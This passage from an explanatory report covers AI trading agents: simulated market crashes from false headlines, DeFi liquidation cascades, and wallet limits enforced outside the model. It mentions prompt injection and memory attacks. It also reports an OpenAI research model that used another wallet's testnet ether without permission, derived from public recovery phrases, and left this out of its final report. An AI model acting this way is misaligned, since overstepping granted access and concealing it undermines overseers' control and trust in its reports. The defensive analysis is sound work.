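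The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The rule sets a band from 5% below to 5% above the average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. Because the agents sold over four minutes, the average fell with the price. In a steady fall from $100 to $92 over four minutes, for example, the average ends at $96.80 and the lower edge at $91.96, which the price never reaches. The pause did start in the faster 2010-sized crash, where it limited the fall to 12.9%.

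### How far the simulation fits real agents

In the main simulation, every agent sells its whole position in one order, waits the same time between decisions and uses the same model. The researchers changed these assumptions one at a time and measured how often the false headline still caused a crash.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
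| Waiting times between 60 and 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Value traders buy twice as fast | 0% | 100% |

Timing matters most, and it is the least realistic part of the main simulation because real owners run their agents on different schedules. But even with varied waiting times, 600 agents crashed the market in 97% of runs. Mixing the three models hardly helped because they all usually sold in response to the headline.

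Order size may be even less realistic. Each agent has $30,000 in a single stock, and real products often limit what an agent can do. Coinbase sets trade limits, and SoFi's Composer follows rules that the customer sets in advance, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* Some agents may also be harder to mislead than the single models in this test. In the earlier stock-news experiments, one team design reduced the success rate of false items to 9%.

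The number of agents needed to cause a crash also grows with the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, though they would all have to trade one stock on one model's decisions. Together they would hold $45 million of it. The stocks that many agents are likely to own, such as Nvidia, trade in far greater volumes than the simulated one. A smaller stock is therefore more exposed only if enough agents hold it.

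Another simulation found that similar agents can steady a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Claude and Gemini models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of trading rose, the price moved closer to fair value. Their similarity helped because the models recognised when the asset was mispriced and traded to correct it. A false headline removes that advantage by giving them all the same wrong estimate of its value. *Agentic Trading* found no studies of the effect of many agents on a market at scale, and neither simulation used a real market.

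### Forced liquidations in DeFi

Far fewer agents could move a small DeFi market. In the earlier example pool, with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, selling 26 ETH (about $52,000) lowers the price by 5%. Traders would quickly buy ether in the pool and sell it elsewhere, raising the price again, but a small token may have no other market.

Loans can then extend the fall. A DeFi lender typically allows anyone to repay a risky loan and take the collateral at a discount. This forced liquidation becomes possible when the price falls below

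p\* = debt / (threshold × units of collateral)

For a loan of 15,000 USDC against 10 ETH, with a threshold of 80%, the trigger price p\* is 1,875 USDC. Suppose the pool is the only market for the collateral and sets the price the lender uses. After a false report, agents sell 33 ETH and push the price from 2,000 to 1,874. Liquidators take the collateral from five such loans and sell all 50 ETH into the same pool, which lowers the price to about 1,705. That exposes every loan with a trigger price between 1,705 and 1,874 to liquidation, and the cycle, called a liquidation cascade, can repeat. Stopping the agents after their first sales would not stop the cascade, because the lender's contract does not depend on them.

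The closest evidence in FARSIGHT comes from a version in which agents sold their shares once their losses reached 3%, instead of ceasing to trade. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales pushed more agents past the limit. A real cascade could be much smaller, because borrowers' trigger prices vary, whereas all the agents had the same 3% limit.

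Many DeFi venues have no shared way to pause trading. Some developers can pause their own contracts, but trading continues elsewhere. A lender that pauses liquidations while prices keep falling may end up with loans worth more than their collateral.

A cascade of forced selling hit crypto markets on 10 October 2025, after President Donald Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions closed by force within about a day, roughly $10 billion of them on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Most were perpetual futures rather than DeFi loans, but closing a losing bet on rising prices also means selling into a falling market.

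AI agents played no known part in this cascade. The news was real, and the venues' ordinary liquidation systems forced the sales. Trading records do not show whether a seller was a language-model agent, so some may have been, but high leverage is enough to explain the cascade.

### Official concern in 2026

The Bank of England's public position changed within about a year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month also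 examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

In her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that agents responding alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. She also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so her warning concerned future use.

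The Bank is looking for better evidence through BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which Germany's central bank is also a partner. The project simulates a market in which language models act as portfolio managers. It aims to identify what makes these agents behave alike and to compare them with fixed-rule traders, which could show how much of the danger is specific to language models.

Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other US House Democrats sent a letter with 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 23 June. They asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk of herding among agents with similar training data or goals. They also asked about agents acting on manipulated information, prompt injection or social-media rumours. The letter mainly concerned stockbrokers, but the lawmakers expected agentic trading to spread to cryptocurrency. They requested answers by 31 July.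 The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

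## Limits enforced outside the model

An owner can limit what one agent may sign, but cannot pause trading across the whole market. A wallet policy is a set of these signing limits, and ordinary code checks each transaction against it before the transaction goes through. The model can propose any transaction, but nothing it outputs can change the policy or override the check.

### The argument for outside limits

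Owners can set wallet policies that limit what a model can sign, using rules the model cannot change. The usual argument for doing so is that no known method makes a language model reliable against every hostile input, and most blockchain payments cannot be reversed.

The first premise has held so far. Newer models resist crude attacks much better than 2024 models did, but GPT-5.5 still followed a planted credit-card recommendation in all ten runs of a 2026 test. Nobody has proved that a fully reliable model is impossible, so the premise may one day be false. Even then, owners would need limits, because some attacks work even when the model makes no mistake. A model router can add a transfer after the model makes the right decision, and a thief with the agent's key can bypass the model.

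The second premise has exceptions. Stablecoin issuers sometimes freeze stolen coins, and the attacker who emptied Grok's wallet returned 80% of the money, but owners cannot count on either. Customers of ordinary brokers are not much better protected. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), an article by the comparison site Finder, reports that Robinhood's customers assume all the risk of trades their agents make. The US protection scheme for brokerage customers replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails, but does not cover bad trades.

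The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that simple rules can separate harmful transactions from useful ones. They can when the harm is visible in the recipient, the amount or the token, but not when an agent sells ether at a fair price because of a false headline, since that transaction is identical to a sale prompted by true news. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concede a general version of this point about their own system. It proves that an action breaks none of the written rules, which is weaker than proving that the action is safe.

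### Whether better models would be enough

Patlan and colleagues discuss lists of approved addresses and outside confirmation as safeguards, but prefer training models to understand their financial responsibilities, as an auditor or a certified financial officer does. A well-trained model could pay a legitimate new supplier that a fixed list would block. The best evidence that this might work is their fine-tuning experiment, which cut the success rate of memory attacks from 85.1% to 1.7%.

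The comparison with a financial officer can also support limits enforced outside the model. Companies trust their financial officers but still commonly require a second signature on large payments, because an honest and competent person can misread a figure or accept a forged invoice.

Training and limits also reduce different parts of the expected loss:

expected loss = p × L

Suppose a wallet holds $200,000 and has a 50% chance each year of one harmful episode that could empty it. The expected annual loss is, at worst, $100,000. Training that reduces the chance to 5% lowers this figure to $10,000. Capping the loss per episode at $10,000 lowers it to $5,000 without any improvement in the model, and combining the cap with the training lowers it to $500. Training alone would have to reduce the chance to 0.25% to achieve the same result. A test with 121 attacks, like the one Patlan and colleagues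 ran, is far too small to confirm such a rate, especially against attackers who adapt.

### How a wallet enforces limits

An ordinary blockchain account has no spending rules, but its owner can keep the key in a signing service that checks each request before signing it. The owner can instead use a smart contract wallet, which holds the assets and releases them only when a transaction satisfies its rules. The network then enforces the limits, even if an intruder controls the agent's server.

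A smart contract wallet can accept several keys with different powers. The owner keeps the main key offline and gives the agent a delegated key, often called a session key, which permits only certain actions and expires after perhaps a week. To make a swap, the agent's software signs a request with this key. The wallet verifies the signature, checks the contract, function and amount in the request against the key's permissions, and either carries out the swap or cancels the transaction. A thief who copies the session key gets only its narrow permissions, and the owner can revoke the key without moving the assets.

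A list of approved contracts does not by itself prevent theft. Many exchange contracts let the caller choose the address that receives the purchased tokens, so an agent restricted to a reputable exchange could still buy ether with the owner's money and send it to a thief. The policy must also require that purchased tokens go to the owner's wallet, and it must restrict spending approvals.

To enforce a spending cap over time, the wallet has to keep a running total. If S is the amount already spent and C is the cap, the wallet allows a new payment a only when

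S + a ≤ C

If S returns to zero at midnight, an agent can spend the whole cap at 11:59 p.m. and again at 12:01 a.m. Capping total spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this, but the contract has to store more information and so costs more to use.

Safe is a smart contract wallet that normally requires signatures from a set number of owners, such as two out of three. Its allowance module, an add-on contract, lets another key, such as one held by an agent, spend up to a fixed amount of a token. The allowance can renew after a chosen period. However, the agent can send the tokens to any address. To restrict which functions the agent calls and which recipients it sends tokens to, the owner needs another add-on, such as Zodiac Roles.

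Coinbase's developer wallets use a signing service. In the version available in 2025, developers wrote rules that accepted or rejected requests based on details such as value and recipient, and the service refused any request that matched no rule. The value rule applied to each transaction, so developers needed another mechanism to cap the daily total. If the credential for editing the rules is on the agent's server, an intruder on that server can remove the rules.

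The draft standard ERC-8004 provides registries for agents' identity, reputation and validation. It does not include spending limits, although Mao and colleagues describe it as including them. An owner still has to set limits in the wallet, even for a registered agent.

### Simulation, delays, approvals and halts

Before signing a transaction, a wallet can simulate it on a copy of the blockchain's current state and compare the resulting balances with the agent's request. If the request was to swap 1 ether for about 2,000 USDC and the simulation shows 10 ether leaving, the wallet does not sign. It must also check for new spending approvals, like those that led jaredfromsubway.eth to lose its tokens, because they do not change any balance at first.

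The result can still change between the simulation and the real transaction, because other people trade in the meantime. A hostile contract may also behave well only under simulation. A safer wallet checks the balances again at the end of the real transaction and cancels the whole transaction if they fall outside the permitted range. A slippage limit does this for the price of one trade, while a balance check can cover the whole wallet.

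A wallet can announce a payment, wait perhaps 24 hours, and then carry it out unless the owner cancels. This delay would ruin most trades, but it suits withdrawals to new addresses and changes to the wallet's policy. A sensible policy lets the owner lower a limit immediately but delays any increase, even one the owner requests.

The wallet can require a person to approve payments above a threshold. The threshold should apply to the running total, or the agent could avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small ones. Patlan and colleagues suggest requesting approval through a separate channel, such as email or a phone notification. The message should show the recipient and amount taken from the transaction itself, because a misled agent may describe them wrongly.

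An agent's autonomy depends on how often a person has to step in. At Level 2 of the scale that Mao and colleagues use, the agent acts freely within a policy and people review its work periodically. At Level 1, it carries out only approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide on exceptions. An agent can be at Level 2 for trades and Level 1 for withdrawals.

A halt stops the agent when ordinary code detects a problem, such as a 3% loss in a day, without input from the model. In the FARSIGHT simulations, such halts removed most of the damage that agents added to a crash. The owner can also give a monitoring program a key that can only pause the wallet, so a thief who steals the key can cause inconvenience but cannot take money. The halt should still allow the agent or its owner to repay loans, because otherwise a pause could lead to a forced liquidation.

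### What a $10,000 daily cap protects

Suppose a wallet holds 25 ether at $2,000 each, worth $50,000 in total. The policy lets the agent trade only between ether and a dollar stablecoin, and everything it buys must return to the wallet. The agent can sell at most $10,000 of the two combined each day. Each trade must bring in at least 99% of the value of what the agent sells, based on prices from an independent source.

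An attacker who controls every decision can make each trade as bad as the policy permits. The largest daily loss is then

turnover × tolerance = $10,000 × 1% = $100

If nobody notices for 30 days, the attack costs about $3,000. Network fees are extra and need a separate cap, because a compromised agent could deliberately overpay them. The calculation covers only losses from bad execution. If the agent holds ether while its price falls by 10%, the wallet loses $5,000 even though the agent has broken no rule.

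The protection depends on all the rules working together. If the agent can choose the recipient, the attacker can take the full $10,000 on the first day without making bad trades. The tolerance does not prevent this, because a transfer brings nothing back to compare with a price.

A cap on each trade doesn't limit the total loss from repeated trades. Suppose the owner limits every trade to $10,000 but sets no daily limit. The attacker makes the agent swap $10,000 back and forth, losing $100 each time to a trader or pool that the attacker controls. After 400 trades, only $10,000 of the original $50,000 is left. At one trade per Ethereum block, this takes 80 minutes.

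The tolerance also fails if the reference price is wrong. If the reference price of a purchased token is k times its true value, the largest loss is

turnover × (1 − 0.99 / k)

An attacker can make k very large by creating a worthless token and trading it with themselves at $1. If the reference price comes from those trades, the agent can spend $10,000 on the token and still pass the 1% test. A list of approved tokens prevents this, so the tolerance should not be used without such a list.

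An error that undervalues the token can be worse, because the turnover cap uses the same price. Suppose the feed values ether at $20, as Moonwell's faulty feed drastically undervalued cbETH. Selling all 25 ether then counts as $500 of turnover, and the tolerance allows any payment of at least $495. A second cap measured in tokens, such as 5 ether a day, would limit the loss to about $9,900.

| Condition | Largest loss |
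|---|---|
| All the rules work | $100 a day |
| Reference price of the purchased token is 10% too high | $1,000 a day |
| Reference price of the purchased token is twice its true value | $5,050 a day |
| Agent may buy a worthless token | $10,000 a day |
| Agent may choose the recipient | $10,000 a day |
| Each trade has a cap, but there is no daily total | $40,000 in 80 minutes |
| Reference price of ether is $20 | $49,505 in one trade |

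### A test of running totals

Wu and colleagues measured the difference between checking each payment alone and keeping a total. They simulated an agent that could transfer up to 500 units of money a day. In one attack the agent split a larger sum into small transfers, and in the other it tried to change the limit itself. Their system, called ePCA, translated each proposed action into a logical formula and used a program called a solver to check it against two rules:

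- The total sent so far must not exceed the daily limit.
- Only someone with a privilege level of at least 10 may change the limit from 500. The agent's level was 1.

The paper compared ePCA with a conventional check that looked at each action alone, and with a language model acting as a judge. The table shows the share of attacks each one stopped. The paper labels these figures accuracy, but they match its other statistics only if they are read as the share of attacks stopped.

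| Model | Each action alone | Language-model judge | ePCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

The conventional check mainly failed on sequences in which every step was acceptable by itself. It is unclear why the check did so much better with Gemini Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no valid runs. The only false alarms came from the judge with GPT-5.4, which blocked 6.7% of legitimate transfers.

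The judge took about 15 seconds per decision, longer than Ethereum takes to add a block, while ePCA's solver took 0.44 milliseconds. The solver's figure excludes the time the agent takes to produce its request, so the full gap in time is smaller, but a rule check like this is clearly fast enough for trading.

ePCA's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the two rules describe exactly the two attacks in the test. Wu and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and not as a measure of security in general. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the checker and that every action passes through it. The test used simulated transfers, with no market prices or real wallet, so it supports keeping a running total but does not test the $100 figure in the example above.

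In a second test, Wu and colleagues had an agent driven by Kimi K2.5 try to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. The policy let it read the data but then barred that session from connecting to the internet. The agent gave up after 12 rounds, but the test was run only once. A wallet could apply a similar rule by refusing payments to new recipients in any session that has read public posts, though this would also block some legitimate payments.

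### The mistaken $250,000 transfer

Limits can also prevent losses that no attacker planned. For example, the agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gave its entire token holding to a stranger who had told it a story about a sick uncle and asked for 4 SOL. The story was apparently made up, but nobody tricked the agent into sending more than the stranger requested.

Reports value the gift very differently. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* values the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and about $442,000 at a later peak. The second value is close to the $441,000 in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) and the owner's figure of $450,000. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and got only about $40,000, because there were too few buyers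 for a sale that large.

According to K99.1FM, the agent's instructions included "make no mistakes". A model can lose, misread or misapply an instruction like this, as Lobstar Wilde did after its session crashed. A cap of $500 per day on gifts would have blocked the transfer regardless of any error the agent made about its balance. The cap would have interfered little with the agent's normal giving, which was a few hundred dollars at a time.

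The cap would have had to cover every token in the wallet. The owner, pashpashpash, had funded the agent with $50,000, but the tokens the agent mistakenly sent had come from a stranger. A policy that limited only the owner's original deposit would not have stopped the transfer. It is safer to refuse transfers of any token the owner has not set a limit for.

The owner, quoted by ITC.ua, advises giving agents desires and a personality instead of guardrails, and not telling them what they cannot do. This may make an agent more entertaining, but the advice applies only to prompts. A wallet can enforce a $500 cap without the model being told about it, so the agent could have had the same personality and kept nearly all its tokens.

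### OpenAI's model and someone else's wallet

The second case also involved no attacker, but a policy on the agent's own wallet would not have prevented it. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a prototype for crypto trading. The task included deploying smart contracts on the Sepolia test network, which requires a small fee in test ether. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from one it found, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

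The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model first tried to get test ether from services that give it away. When that failed, it wrote a script that derived accounts from recovery phrases commonly used by developers. These phrases are public, so anyone can work out the private keys. The model checked 362 addresses, found one with enough test ether and signed the transaction with that address's key. It moved no ether to another wallet, but the account paid the network fees.

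The reasoning log quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* includes the question of whether the model could use the funds ethically, and the conclusion that the ether was effectively abandoned and had no value. The model's final report did not mention the borrowed account, and OpenAI found out only on 25 September, three months later. OpenAI published its description of the incident in October.

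The tokens were worthless, and Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the model was still in internal training, so the case is weak evidence of how often released models would take real money. But it shows a model reasoning its way to using funds without permission, with no hostile input. OpenAI had reported six other cases in September, including a model that used an exposed API key without authorisation, though it said its disclosures did not indicate how common such behaviour was.

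A spending cap on an OpenAI-supplied wallet would have made no difference, because the model signed with someone else's key. The limit has to cover every way the agent can send a transaction. OpenAI responded by blocking live internet access in similar cases and setting up alerts for security staff if a model gains access anyway.

A DeFi agent needs access to the blockchain to work, but its owner can filter what it sends. An agent usually reads balances and submits transactions through the same kind of service. A filter in front of that service can let the agent read prices and balances but reject any transaction that did not come through the approved wallet. An alert for unusual behaviour might also have caught the search through 362 addresses before the model found one it could use.

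This filter works regardless of why the agent acted, so it would stop the same transaction if an attacker had led the agent to use a stranger's wallet. A cap on gifts would likewise stop both an accidental transfer and one ordered by a thief.

### New tokens and slow approvals

Patlan and colleagues object that lists of approved addresses are impractical for people who often deal with new ones. The problem is greatest for an agent that trades newly launched tokens, because it cannot carry out its strategy if the list excludes them. Adding tokens automatically, for example once they reach a certain trading volume, encourages wash trading to meet the threshold.

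The owner can instead have the agent trade new tokens from a separate wallet with a small balance, and only established tokens from the main wallet. If the separate wallet holds $500, the agent can buy any token it finds and lose no more than $500. The small balance also limits the profit from any new token that succeeds. An owner who wants to put $50,000 into unknown tokens risks losing that much, with or without an agent.

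Human approval has a similar drawback. A trade may no longer be worth making if the owner takes an hour to approve it. Patlan and colleagues call manual confirmation a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. Owners who receive frequent requests can also start approving them out of habit. If an agent makes 20 requests a day and one request in a year is malicious, the owner will have been right to approve the other 7,299. Many people switch approvals off instead, as in most of the coding sessions exposed in the study of model routers.

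Asking the owner for approval less often is better than asking them to be more careful. In the worked example, ordinary trades can lose at most $100 a day through bad execution, so they don't need approval. The owner could reserve approval for adding a recipient, admitting a token or raising a limit, which might happen a few times a month. Each request would then be unusual enough to deserve attention.

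### When the limits fail

Policies are programs and may contain mistakes. In November 2017, a flaw in code shared by Parity's multi-signature wallets let a user destroy that code, permanently locking more than 500,000 ether. The ether would have remained available in ordinary accounts. Add-ons for smart contract wallets carry a similar risk. A Safe module can move money without the owners' usual signatures, so a faulty one could empty a wallet that was secure before the module was installed.

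People can also remove a limit, as Bankr's developers did with their block on Grok's replies, or approve the wrong change, as Bybit's signers did. Patlan and colleagues warn that an attacker could edit a list of approved addresses or persuade its owner to add a malicious address.

Even imperfect limits are useful because a few short rules are easier to check than a language model with billions of parameters. An auditor can read a $10,000 daily cap in full and test it at $9,999 and $10,001, but nobody can test a model on every message it might receive. This advantage shrinks as the policy grows, and a policy with hundreds of exceptions is hard to audit. Wu and colleagues consider their own method better suited to a few firm prohibitions than to broad commercial rules.

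Delaying policy changes gives the owner time to notice a mistake or an intruder, provided the alert goes somewhere the intruder does not control. If limits can be changed only from a device separate from the agent's server, an intruder who breaks into the server must also break into that device to change them.

The simplest backup is to keep most of the money where the agent can't reach it. Robinhood requires a dedicated, separately funded account for its customers' agents, and a DeFi owner can do the same by keeping the rest of the money in a second wallet whose key the agent has never had. Refilling the agent's wallet by hand takes time, but a program that refills it automatically would keep sending money after a thief gained access. With an automatic refill of $2,000 a day, the owner could lose another $2,000 each day until someone turned it off.
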